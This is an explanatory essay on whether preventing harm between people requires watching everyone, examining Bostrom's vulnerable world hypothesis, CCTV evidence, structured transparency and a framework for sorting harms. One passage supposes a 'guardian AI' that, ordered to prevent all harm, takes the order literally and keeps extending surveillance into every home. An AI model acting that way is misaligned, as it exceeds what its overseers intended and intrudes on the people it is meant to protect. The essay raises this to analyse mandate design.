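# Whether preventing harm between people requires watching everyone

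## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Pervasive surveillance is the continuous observation of everyone in a population, without prior suspicion of any of them. Police ordinarily watch someone only after a crime or a tip has made that person a suspect. The main argument for watching everyone instead concerns preventive policing, which means stopping illegal acts before anyone carries them out. If a harm is terrible enough, punishing it afterwards does not help its victims, and a protector who waits for grounds for suspicion may be too late to prevent it.

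The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gave the argument its best-known form. He supposed that some future invention might let a handful of people devastate civilization, and he concluded that states would then have to monitor their citizens closely enough to intercept anybody who began preparing such an act. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to murder, or to violence in the home. It runs in three steps:

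1. To stop an act, a protector has to know of it beforehand.
2. Anyone might commit such an act, and might commit it anywhere.
3. So the protector has to watch everyone, everywhere.

Each step is open to question. A locked door stops a burglar whom nobody suspected, so foreknowledge is not always necessary. Some acts require rare materials or uncommon skill, so not just anyone could commit them. The conclusion also requires that watching reveal an act early enough to stop it and clearly enough to tell it from innocent conduct, which neither premise establishes. "Watch" is also a vague term, and how much watching the argument requires depends on what the watching is meant to do.

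### Deterring, investigating and intercepting

Surveillance can deter people from an act, help police investigate it afterwards, or let them intercept it beforehand. Deterrence can require much less surveillance than interception. Suppose a train ticket costs £5, the fine for travelling without one is £100, and an inspector checks one journey in ten. Dodging the fare then costs £10 on average, so anyone who compares the two will buy a ticket. A passenger who doesn't care about the fine will still get through nine times in ten, and the inspector would have to check every ticket to stop them every time.

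In *Panopticon*, a series of letters written in 1787, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed an institution around deterrence. It was a circular "inspection-house", devised by his brother, with cells around the circumference and an inspector's lodge at the centre. Daylight from each cell's outer window makes the prisoner visible from the lodge, while blinds on the lodge's windows and partitions that block stray light hide whether anyone is inside. Bentham wrote that perfection would require watching every person at every instant. Since he thought that impossible, he settled for making each person believe himself watched at every instant, with no way of finding out otherwise. Philosophy Now's *Philosophy and the Panopticon* quotes the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described such surveillance as "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action".

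Bentham wanted each prisoner to be under real inspection for as much of the time as possible. He did not think bluff alone would work, because prisoners try a small transgression, then a larger one, and so learn to tell a loose inspection from a strict one. He also thought the building would keep the guards honest, since the head keeper would see his subordinates as easily as the prisoners, and the public could walk in and look at all of them.

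Research on public cameras fits his caution, up to a point. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis of 76 evaluations, in which cameras were associated with a fall in crime of about 10 per cent. On the meta-analysis's scale, where 1 means no effect, schemes with live monitoring scored 1.17. Schemes that only recorded scored 1.02, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The fall in violent crime was about 4 per cent and could have been due to chance.

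The gap between live and recorded cameras may be partly due to other differences between the schemes. Thirty of the 54 live-watched schemes were British. By the report's counts, 12 of the 14 schemes that combined cameras with several other measures, such as better lighting or security guards, were also British, and these combined schemes had by far the largest effect. Gaffney and her co-authors also rated the quality of the underlying review as low. I would conclude only that cameras deter some crime, mostly against property, and probably deter more of it when someone is watching the footage live.

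Investigators can consult a recording after a crime comes to light, so nobody has to watch live. Ashby (2017), in *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool*, analysed 251,195 crimes that British Transport Police recorded on the railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had footage in 45 per cent of the cases and judged it useful in 29 per cent. Useful footage was associated with higher odds of solving every type of crime except fraud and the possession of drugs or weapons. *Does CCTV help police solve crime?*, from the Australian Institute of Criminology, found a similar association on a rail network, stronger for theft and property damage than for assault. Both results are correlations, but they come from cameras that mostly nobody watched live. According to Intelligent Transport's *CCTV is helping to police Britain's rail system*, British Transport Police generally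 do not watch their cameras live, because there are too many for that to be feasible or worth the money.

Interception is the one use of surveillance that needs someone, or something, to actually be watching. How constant the watching must be depends on how long the preparations stay visible. Bentham pointed out that prisoners would hardly start undermining a wall in his building, since the work takes hours or days and the inspector would notice. If a guard looks in every four hours, a tunnel that takes forty hours to dig will be noticed, an hour's preparation has a three-in-four chance of going unseen, and a punch that takes a second will almost always be missed. Intercepting sudden harms therefore requires continuous watching. The watchers must also be able to act on what they see. A study of 13 English camera schemes, summarised by Gaffney and colleagues, found control-room staff who watched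 crimes happen and could only dial 999, where their calls got no priority.

Bostrom's argument depends on interception because people who accept any punishment cannot be deterred. He grants that catching every perpetrator would not be enough if some of them did not mind being caught.

These uses are easy to confuse. In December 2025, at a Tony Blair Institute event that UnHerd (2026) criticised the following month, the British home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, took Bentham's panopticon as her model for AI in criminal justice. *UK home secretary dreams of AI-powered 'panopticon'* (Irish Legal News) reported that she wanted "the eyes of the state" to be on people at all times and police to "get ahead of the criminals". Bentham's building works by making people believe they are being watched, whereas getting ahead of criminals requires actually watching them. A government minister, Lord Katz,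 replied to critics that there was no plan for mass surveillance of the population.

### Coverage, retention and disclosure

"Total observation" also lumps together three quantities that can move separately.

Coverage is the share of people's lives that some sensor or program takes in. A mobile phone has high coverage, because it goes nearly everywhere its owner goes and carries a microphone, a camera and a location sensor. Retention is how much of that material the system stores, and for how long. A dashboard camera that records over its footage every few hours has low retention, however much road it films. Disclosure is what any person or decision-maker learns from the material. A handbag search at a stadium gate has high disclosure, because the guard sees everything in the bag, including any medicines and letters.

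Ben Garfinkel, in a 2018 talk on the future of surveillance, used a bag search to show that wide coverage doesn't require wide disclosure. An officer without a dog has to open a bag to check it for a bomb, and so sees everything else inside. A bomb-sniffing dog can check every bag in the queue, and if it never errs, the officer learns only whether each bag contains a bomb. The owner can also see that a dog did the checking and hear whether it barked, so the officer would find it hard to lie about the result.

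| System | Coverage | Retention | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bentham's inspection-house | Every cell, day and night | The inspector's memory | Everything in view, to whoever sits in the lodge |
| Recording cameras on a railway | Wherever cameras point | Footage, until the operator erases it | Little, until investigators open the footage |
| Guard who opens every bag | Every bag at the gate | The guard's memory | The full contents |
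| Bomb-sniffing dog | Every bag at the gate | None | Whether the dog barked |

The dog's advantage depends on its accuracy. Each false bark leads to a search of an innocent person's bag, so a dog that barks at one bag in five exposes the belongings of many innocent people. The advantage also depends on explosives having a distinctive smell. An intention to hit someone has no smell, and whether other dangers have a similarly distinctive sign depends on the danger.

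Some harms of surveillance depend on disclosure, and others on coverage. Garfinkel mentioned that the US National Security Agency had a jargon term, LoveInt, for analysts who looked up their partners or former partners. That abuse requires disclosure to a person, so software that screens the data first can prevent much of it. Limiting disclosure does less about a harm Bostrom acknowledges, which is that people who believe everything they do is on the record may become guarded and conventional. This is Bentham's mechanism, which works on dissent as well as on theft. It depends on coverage and what people believe about it, so a system that almost never reports anyone could still have this effect.

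### Preventing all harm and reducing it

Bentham thought constant inspection impossible, and the railway police found live monitoring too expensive, but both were judging human watchers. A program doesn't tire, and adding another feed takes only more computing power. Garfinkel expected surveillance and law enforcement to become heavily automated for similar reasons. Once labour no longer limits surveillance, the most likely limit is the wording of the protector's instructions. The question is therefore especially pressing for a guardian AI, meaning an AI with the task and the power to stop people from harming one another. A human police chief given an impossible order will do what the budget allows, but an AI that took the order literally might keep extending its surveillance.

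Suppose, for illustration, that a city has 1,000 serious assaults a year, that 600 of them happen in 5 per cent of its places, and that a monitoring system stops half of the assaults it can see. Watching those places prevents 300 assaults. Watching the other 95 per cent prevents another 200 but takes nineteen times as much observation. A guardian ordered to reduce harm has to ask whether preventing those 200 is worth the intrusion into every home in the city, and might decide that it isn't. If the order is to prevent all harm, the guardian has to watch every room regardless of the intrusion, because someone might hurt someone in any of them. Even then 500 assaults still happen, so the guardian hasn't fulfilled the order and has to do more. Under this order, the harm done by the watching itself also counts for nothing.

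Some harms do call for something close to the absolute order. If an invention let one person kill millions, a system that stopped 99 in 100 attempts would greatly reduce harm, but over 100 independent attempts the chance that at least one got through would still be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Bringing that chance below 1 per cent would require stopping about 99.99 per cent of attempts. Bostrom makes the same distinction. He asks for extremely reliable prevention of mass destruction, but accepts that a few offenders may slip through when harm builds up from many small acts, such as dangerous emissions. A sensible mandate can therefore be absolute about one kind of harm and proportionate about the rest, and only the absolute part can support the argument for watching everyone.

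### Finding the least observation that serves a mandate

A protective mandate specifies a harm to prevent, who should prevent it and a tolerable rate of failure. For each mandate, the task is to find the least coverage, retention and disclosure that would fulfil it. Each step of this work tests a particular part of the three-step argument.

1. Take the case for watching everyone at its strongest, which is Bostrom's. It gives the best support there is for the premise that anyone might act, anywhere.
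2. Sort harms by what preventing them takes. This tests whether a protector always needs to know of an act beforehand, and whether just anyone could commit it.
3. Count the errors that a system would make if it watched everyone, to see whether watching would yield the knowledge that the argument needs.
4. Compare the arithmetic with practice, in the case of AI companies that scanned their users' conversations for planned violence.
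5. Ask how little the watching could reveal. This tests the slide from "watch everyone" to "learn about everyone", and it is the subject of structured transparency, the practice of arranging information flows so that each party learns only what an agreed purpose needs.
6. Put the conclusion to the guardian AIs that writers have imagined, and ask how much each would really have to see.
7. Ask what would keep the system to its mandate once it exists, since a minimum that quietly grows is no longer a minimum.
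8. Decide, for the mandate in question, how much of the original argument is left.

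## Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He attributes this to luck, because technology policy has not been especially careful or wise. People can't un-invent things, so if the urn holds a black ball, continued research will eventually produce it.

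Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret, but he can persuade his colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why, which spreads the secret. Even if he convinces President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder why, and some of them will work it out, as will scientists abroad. The government could restrict the ingredients instead, but it can't get rid of metal, and if it bans glass, old panes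 will still be everywhere. Many cities are destroyed anyway. States resort to paid informants, raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring, and Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The argument depends heavily on how common the ingredients are. A real nuclear bomb requires fissile material, so a government can concentrate on the few places that handle it. In the story, the ingredients are in every kitchen, so a government has no smaller group to concentrate on, which supports the premise that anyone might act, anywhere.

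### The hypothesis and its threshold

Loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the 2019 population is about 1.15 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. In the Great Depression, by comparison, world output fell by 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. He set the threshold below extinction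 because he thought a lesser catastrophe would still be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

1. States can't watch people and intercept them reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when over 99 per cent of the population strongly objects to the act.
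2. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially where states have vital security interests at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Someone can therefore accept the hypothesis without expecting disaster if they expect at least one of these features to change enough. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has grounds to be confident that it is false.

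He sorts vulnerabilities into four types. Watching individuals is central to only one of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Would watching individuals help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings it about | Easy nukes | Yes, and it may be necessary |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Unclear, and it might make matters worse |
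| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times more severe than the real one | Usually not, because emissions build up slowly and polluters can answer for them later |
| 0 | Well-meaning people cause devastation by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | No, because nobody intends harm |

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how much each use destroys. Bostrom imagines a technology that lets five semi-skilled people build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year. This might not qualify, because most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen in a year that kills billions from a single release, the technology would qualify, and he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

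Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would have been about 7,700 people in 2019. If each could kill a million others, about 1,150 of them would have to succeed to reach the threshold, and if each could kill 100 million, twelve would be enough. They don't need to coordinate or share a motive. The motives he lists include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen.

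### How he rules out the alternatives

Bostrom names four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. His case for the last two depends on showing that the first two, along with several narrower measures, cannot stabilise such a world in general.

Giving up technological progress would mean ending invention nearly everywhere, which Bostrom thinks is unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. He finds selective restraint more promising. For instance, he would discourage research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, because cheaper enrichment makes bombs easier to build. More generally, he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological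 development. This can give people time to develop a defence, but it can't solve the problem if destruction always remains easier than protection.

Secrecy fails because one leak is enough and because other scientists can rediscover the secret. If 100 people know something and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99 per cent. Restricting materials works against some threats but is useless when the ingredients are already everywhere. Deterrence fails against people who accept any punishment. More caution among inventors could help prevent accidents, but one careful laboratory achieves little if a careless one later does the same work.

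The remaining option is to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He states the assumption behind this estimate but doesn't show the arithmetic.

Let N be the number of people who would use the technology destructively, and R the number of them that it would take to devastate civilization. Devastation follows if N is at least as large as R. Nobody knows R in advance, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so that R is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior. Suppose the possible values of R cover k orders of magnitude, with N at the top of the range, since a technology that needed more than N users would not create a Type-1 vulnerability. Halving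 N then saves civilization only if R lies between N/2 and N. On a logarithmic scale that interval has a width of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, so the cut in risk is:

0.30 / k

The cut is 10 per cent if k is 3 and 5 per cent if k is 6. With Bostrom's figure of one person in a million, N is about 7,700, so k is about 3.9 and the cut is about 8 per cent.

The result depends on the prior. If every whole number from 1 to N were equally likely to be R, halving the residual would halve the risk. A log-uniform prior is reasonable for someone who doesn't know whether a weapon would kill a million people or a billion, but someone who knew more about the weapon could get a very different answer.

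The same arithmetic applies to policing, a consequence that Bostrom doesn't draw out. Stopping half of all attempts has the same effect as halving the number of people who make them, so it also cuts the risk by only 0.30/k. These are the cuts for other success rates, if N is 7,700 and police are equally likely to stop each attempt:

| Share of attempts stopped | Cut in Type-1 risk |
| --- | --- |
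| 50 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 77 per cent |

This is why Bostrom demands that surveillance be extremely reliable. A mediocre surveillance system would reduce Type-1 risk about as little as a mediocre campaign to make people kinder, and it would intrude on far more lives.

He rejects the alternatives as general solutions, ones that would work for whatever the urn might contain. A measure that would fail against bombs made from glass and batteries may still work against a particular danger. He accepts this for biology, where he suggests background checks on laboratory staff, licences for amateur experimenters, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that buyers don't need their own synthesis machines. He also advises that anyone trying to stabilise civilization might prudently start with partial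 measures like these. His rejection of the alternatives therefore supports universal surveillance most strongly for a protector who has to be ready for unknown technologies, and much less for one who knows which danger to guard against.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with an imagined system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, which AI interprets in real time, classifying the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.

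If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", large offices staffed around the clock. There a "freedom officer" watches the video and listens to the audio. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles.

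The design has some protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human supervisors check on the officers. Bostrom deliberately chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the range of ways a state could use such a system.

In a note, he adds that eyeglasses could replace the necklace and suggests another way to review alerts. The system would remove identifying details from a suspicious feed and send it to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who would have a duty to watch it and vote on whether to investigate. If at least ten voted yes, the authorities would receive the feed with the identity restored. A jury would then make the judgement instead of an officer, but because only ten votes are needed, an activity that alarms a tenth of the public would have about an even chance of reaching the police.

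In another note, Bostrom suggests a partial version in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and he proposes the tags as a substitute for jail. This version would spare most people the tag, but it drops the premise that anyone might be a plotter. It would work only as well as the list picked out real plotters, and whoever compiled the list would have to know enough about the whole population to decide who belonged on it.

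The Panopticon has almost total coverage, but it discloses less than the description first suggests, because for most people only software sees the feed. Bostrom doesn't say how long the system would keep recordings, although cheap storage is one of his reasons for thinking it affordable. Encryption would not hide much from the system, since the cameras could see whatever a person typed or read on a screen.

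Whether the system could stop a given attack depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether anyone could tell them apart from activities that nobody wants to ban. Bostrom raises these questions but does not settle them. He thinks it plausible that a state making full use of today's technology could handle a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities, but he presents no trial or model to support this.

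He also argues that one country's system would not be enough. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, even to respect a constitutional right to privacy, would endanger everyone else. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. His argument for surveillance therefore connects to his argument for global governance.

### What it would cost

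Bostrom suggests that continuously monitoring everyone may soon be affordable. If the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, he writes, the world could monitor its entire population for less than 1 per cent of world output. He offers the US$140 figure as an example and does not estimate the actual cost.

In 2019 world output was a little over $11,000 a person at market exchange rates, so a system costing $140 a person would have taken about 1.2 per cent of it. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output was somewhat over $17,000 a person and the share would have been about 0.8 per cent. Bostrom's claim that the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output was true for 2019 by the second measure and slightly false by the first. Market rates are the better measure for cameras, chips and data centres, which cost similar amounts everywhere,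 and parity rates for the wages of local officers.

Whether $140 is a realistic price matters more than the difference between the two measures. The total would have been about $1.1 trillion in 2019, or 1.6 cents per person per hour, and would have to cover recording, transmission, interpretation by AI and a share of the monitoring stations. The burden would also be heavier in poor countries, taking 14 per cent of output in one that produced $1,000 a person. Richer countries would have to pay for the system there or accept a gap in coverage, and a gap would defeat the purpose if one release anywhere could cause a catastrophe.

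Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would plausibly save money even without preventing a cataclysm, since it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce the cost of police, courts and prisons. That would be true only if the system worked as claimed and saved over a trillion dollars a year.

### What he claims and what he leaves open

Bostrom concludes that there is a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and preventive policing, meaning a reason that counts in favour but that others may outweigh. He reaches no overall verdict, and he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of building these powers because he thinks they are already well known. Those he lists include despots becoming safe from rebellion and majorities imposing their views on people who could once have hidden.

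Bostrom's argument also covers only a narrow class of acts. It supports the ability to suppress, with extreme reliability, what a very large supermajority strongly rejects, which in his account of the default condition means over 99 per cent of the population. Mass murder with a pathogen meets that threshold, but drug use, illegal migration and most protests don't, because far more than one person in a hundred would defend them. The tag would record all of these acts, so the limit has to come from the rules for using it.

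Bostrom says the strength of the reason for more surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. That fits the two together, but it overstates the case for surveillance alone. The hypothesis could be true because of a Type-2a technology, which gives states an incentive to go to war, and he concedes that stronger domestic surveillance might make that danger worse. The case for watching individuals should therefore depend on the probability of a Type-1 vulnerability and of the few Type-2b cases where people can hide the damage they do.

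Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends mass surveillance. Those who think he does can point to the policy implications at the start of his paper. There he says that a general capacity to deal with technologies that let individuals cause mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the technology did. He also advises anyone with influence over policing capacity to consider that fundamental change may be the only general protection. His defenders point to the disclaimers. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, takes their side in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, which names a 2023 article by Hobson and Corry as an example of misunderstanding and says that the measures Bostrom suggests raise the potential for totalitarianism in proportion to the size of the threat.

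Bostrom asserts that a general defence against Type-1 technologies would require surveillance of everyone, but not that the defence would be worth its drawbacks. Critics who attribute the second claim to him are wrong, but their mistake is understandable, because the paper appeared in a policy journal and its opening summary states the requirement without his reservations.

Bostrom can also be read as more cautious about surveillance than he is. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, reads the proposal as an extreme solution, best considered when the hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. But Bostrom warns that there might be only hours or days between a discovery and its misuse, so he considers building the system early and keeping it on standby.

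### How many people want mass destruction

Bostrom gives no data for his estimate of one person in a million, and it may be too high. Most terrorists have wanted something other than the end of civilization, such as territory or a change of government, and a state can sometimes bargain with them or address their grievances. Probably fewer people want destruction for its own sake, and many of them are too disorganized to carry out a plan. Large attacks have also been rare, even though determined people could already do great damage.

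The best reply is that the number need not be large. Even if the true figure were one in 100 million, or 77 people in 2019, they would reach the threshold by killing about 15 million each. On the log-uniform assumption, a figure 100 times lower would cut the Type-1 risk by only about half, as would stopping 99 per cent of attempts.

Past attacks may also have been rare because the weapons were hard to get, not only because few people wanted to use them. Some people tried to get them and failed. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He also compares would-be bombers to malicious hackers, some of whom act from curiosity or for ransom. He accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear bomb than would break into a computer, but nobody knows how many fewer. The rarity of attacks while mass destruction was difficult is therefore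 weak evidence of how many people would attempt it if it became easy. Whether it will ever become easy is a separate dispute.

### Whether a black ball exists

Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, cheap instructions that would let someone cause a catastrophe and that governments could barely control. He contrasts the vulnerable world hypothesis with a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. He believed something like this for most of his life, but he now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously and doubts that open, aggressive basic research should continue forever.

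Part of his case is that past dangers were hard to foresee. Admiral William Leahy, who was chief of staff of the US armed forces in the Second World War and had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each thinly coated with oxide. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire and would find it implausible, until their chemists learned enough to start one that could spread across the planet. He hasn't done the detailed calculations, so the example shows only how a civilization might live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it.

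Bostrom notes that energy is not what makes real nuclear weapons expensive, since the electricity equivalent to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 at five cents a kilowatt-hour. He also quotes Ted Taylor, an American weapons designer, who said that a crude bomb able to knock down the World Trade Center would take high explosives, some hardware-store items and about a dozen kilograms of plutonium-oxide powder. The powder is the hardest of these to get because there is no known easy way to make it. This supports Bostrom's claim that luck played a part, but it also shows that one scarce ingredient can be enough to keep most people from getting a weapon.

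One argument for the friendly view is that a simple recipe for ruin, if one were possible, would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the science can search directly for the dangerous ones. He concedes that the hypothesis can't be tested in the usual way, because it concerns all future technologies and even a catastrophe would not show that catastrophe had been nearly inevitable.

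Another objection is that protective inventions might cancel the dangerous ones. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered virus without surveillance. If each danger had an antidote, faster invention might even be safer, since it would shorten the wait for the antidote. Nielsen offers some support for this when he says that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on circumstances as well as physics. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters.

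Bostrom's definitions allow for antidotes. He says that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, and a technology that cheap vaccines already defeat would not create a Type-1 vulnerability. He can also reply that discovering a defence is different from having it everywhere, since a vaccine would have to reach billions of people before an attacker succeeded once. But if "Type-1 vulnerability" includes only the dangers against which other defences have failed, the need for surveillance almost follows from the definition, and the dispute is over how often such dangers arise.

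Ćirković objects to Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn. He argues that technologies depend on one another, so researchers could map future ones, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game that shows what each invention requires. They could then find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can't describe every part but knows what each group of parts does and which tend to fail. Existing forecasting methods, such as expert surveys and patent analysis, would be a start. He admits that the map is far off, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls it impossible.

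Bostrom already allows for something similar when he imagines balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. The greater difficulty is that a good map of dangerous technologies would help anyone looking for one. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk by producing hazardous information, and Nielsen observes that naming a dangerous technology can be almost enough to bring it into existence. Nielsen recounts that after an interview with Taylor appeared in a book, the physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out the bomb design that Taylor had refused to describe. A mapping project would therefore have to keep parts of its map secret, and Bostrom thinks secrecy is unreliable.

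### Whether surveillance creates the people it looks for

Bostrom mostly treats the apocalyptic residual as a fixed part of human diversity. Ćirković argues that its size depends on how people live, and in particular on whether they live under totalitarianism. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites an alien civilization to invade.

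Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the residual. Some people embrace its contempt for life, and others lose faith in the world because of what it has done to them. Expanding surveillance could then start a vicious circle, in which creeping totalitarianism embitters more people and the state responds to the growing threat with more surveillance. He would reduce the danger by opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalizing those they have affected.

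His evidence is a novel and a body of scholarship on totalitarian regimes. Surveillance plausibly radicalizes some people, but the size of the effect is unknown. He doesn't measure how many people it radicalizes, or whether they turn against humanity rather than against their government. The novel also contains a counterexample, since Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by extreme environmentalism.

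Even so, we can work out how large the effect would have to be for surveillance to backfire. Suppose surveillance multiplies the number of would-be attackers by m and stops a share s of their attempts. The number who get through falls only if s is greater than 1 − 1/m. If surveillance doubles the number of would-be attackers, it must stop more than half of the attempts, and if it multiplies them tenfold, it must stop more than 90 per cent. A system as reliable as Bostrom wants would easily stop enough. If it doubled the number of would-be attackers and stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the number who got through would still fall fiftyfold.

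A half-built or unreliable system could fail the test, and so could one that radicalized people outside its reach, such as citizens of a country without such a system. The calculation also assumes that the system is equally good at stopping everyone it embitters, but it may be worse at stopping an embittered freedom officer who knows how it works.

### Whether the watching state would lower the total risk

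The argument also requires that stopping individuals make the world safer overall. States have killed very large numbers of their own citizens, and a government that could see everything would find it easier to do so again. It might also develop dangerous weapons to prevent its overthrow. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that a mass killing by a government would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy today, but that an AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. He adds that in many such cases the ruler would also have less reason to kill, because an unchallengeable ruler with an automated economy could easily leave everyone alive and comfortable.

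As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a Type-1 technology will appear this century and that, if it does, it will devastate civilization by default. On the log-uniform assumption, with 7,700 potential attackers, a system that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would lower the chance of devastation by about 5 percentage points. On these grounds, the system would be worth having only if it raised the chance of the state causing an equally terrible outcome by less than that. If the chance of a Type-1 technology were 1 per cent, the limit would be about half a percentage point. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk, and Bostrom doesn't attempt one.

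## Sorting harms by whether preventing them requires watching everyone

Bostrom's argument assumes a weapon made from ingredients found in every kitchen and people whom no punishment would stop. Most protective mandates concern quite different harms, such as assaults in a city or fraud at a bank. Before applying his conclusion to such a mandate, a judge has to check how much the harm has in common with the one Bostrom imagines.

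### Six questions to ask about a harm

Bostrom's three questions, about how fast an attack is, how visible its preparation is and how far it resembles innocent conduct, test whether watching would work. They don't test whether it is necessary, because his scenario has already excluded the alternatives. For ordinary harms the alternatives are still open, so the test needs more questions:

1. Would the prospect of punishment stop the people who might do it?
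2. Can anyone repair the harm afterwards?
3. Does the preparation take long, and does it look different from innocent conduct?
4. Does the act require something scarce, such as a rare material or an uncommon skill?
5. Can the victim or a bystander call for help in time?
6. How many failures can the mandate tolerate?

The question about preparation covers all three of Bostrom's. Most of the others point to a way to manage without watching everyone. If punishment deters people, police can investigate afterwards. If money can make up for the loss, a court can order compensation. If the means of causing harm are scarce, the protector can watch those means. If victims can call for help, they decide when anyone else learns what is happening to them.

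None of these alternatives is perfect, so whether they suffice depends on how many failures the mandate allows. Suppose a city would have 1,000 assaults a year if nobody tried to prevent them. The threat of punishment prevents 600, and calls for help stop a quarter of the remaining 400, which leaves 300. That meets a mandate to keep assaults below 350 without any further watching. Keeping them below 100 would take more prevention, though perhaps only better street lighting. If the mandate allows no assaults at all, none of these measures would meet it, and universal cameras probably wouldn't either.

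Watching everyone is necessary only if the perpetrators ignore punishment, nobody can undo the damage, the means are everywhere, nobody can call for help in time, and the mandate allows almost no failures. Even then, however terrible the harm, watching everyone can prevent it only if the preparation is visible early enough for someone to act.

### Seven harms compared

The answers below describe typical cases, and some are debatable. A weapon that anyone could make would be a Type-1 vulnerability in Bostrom's terms.

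| Harm | Would punishment deter? | Can anyone repair it? | Is preparation long and visible? | Are the means scarce? | Can anyone call for help in time? | Failures tolerable | Does prevention require watching everyone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A weapon anyone could make | Not everyone | No | Unknown before the invention | No | No | Almost none | Possibly, if the preparation is visible |
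| An engineered pathogen | Not everyone | No | Long, but resembles research | Yes, for now | No | Almost none | Not while the means stay scarce |
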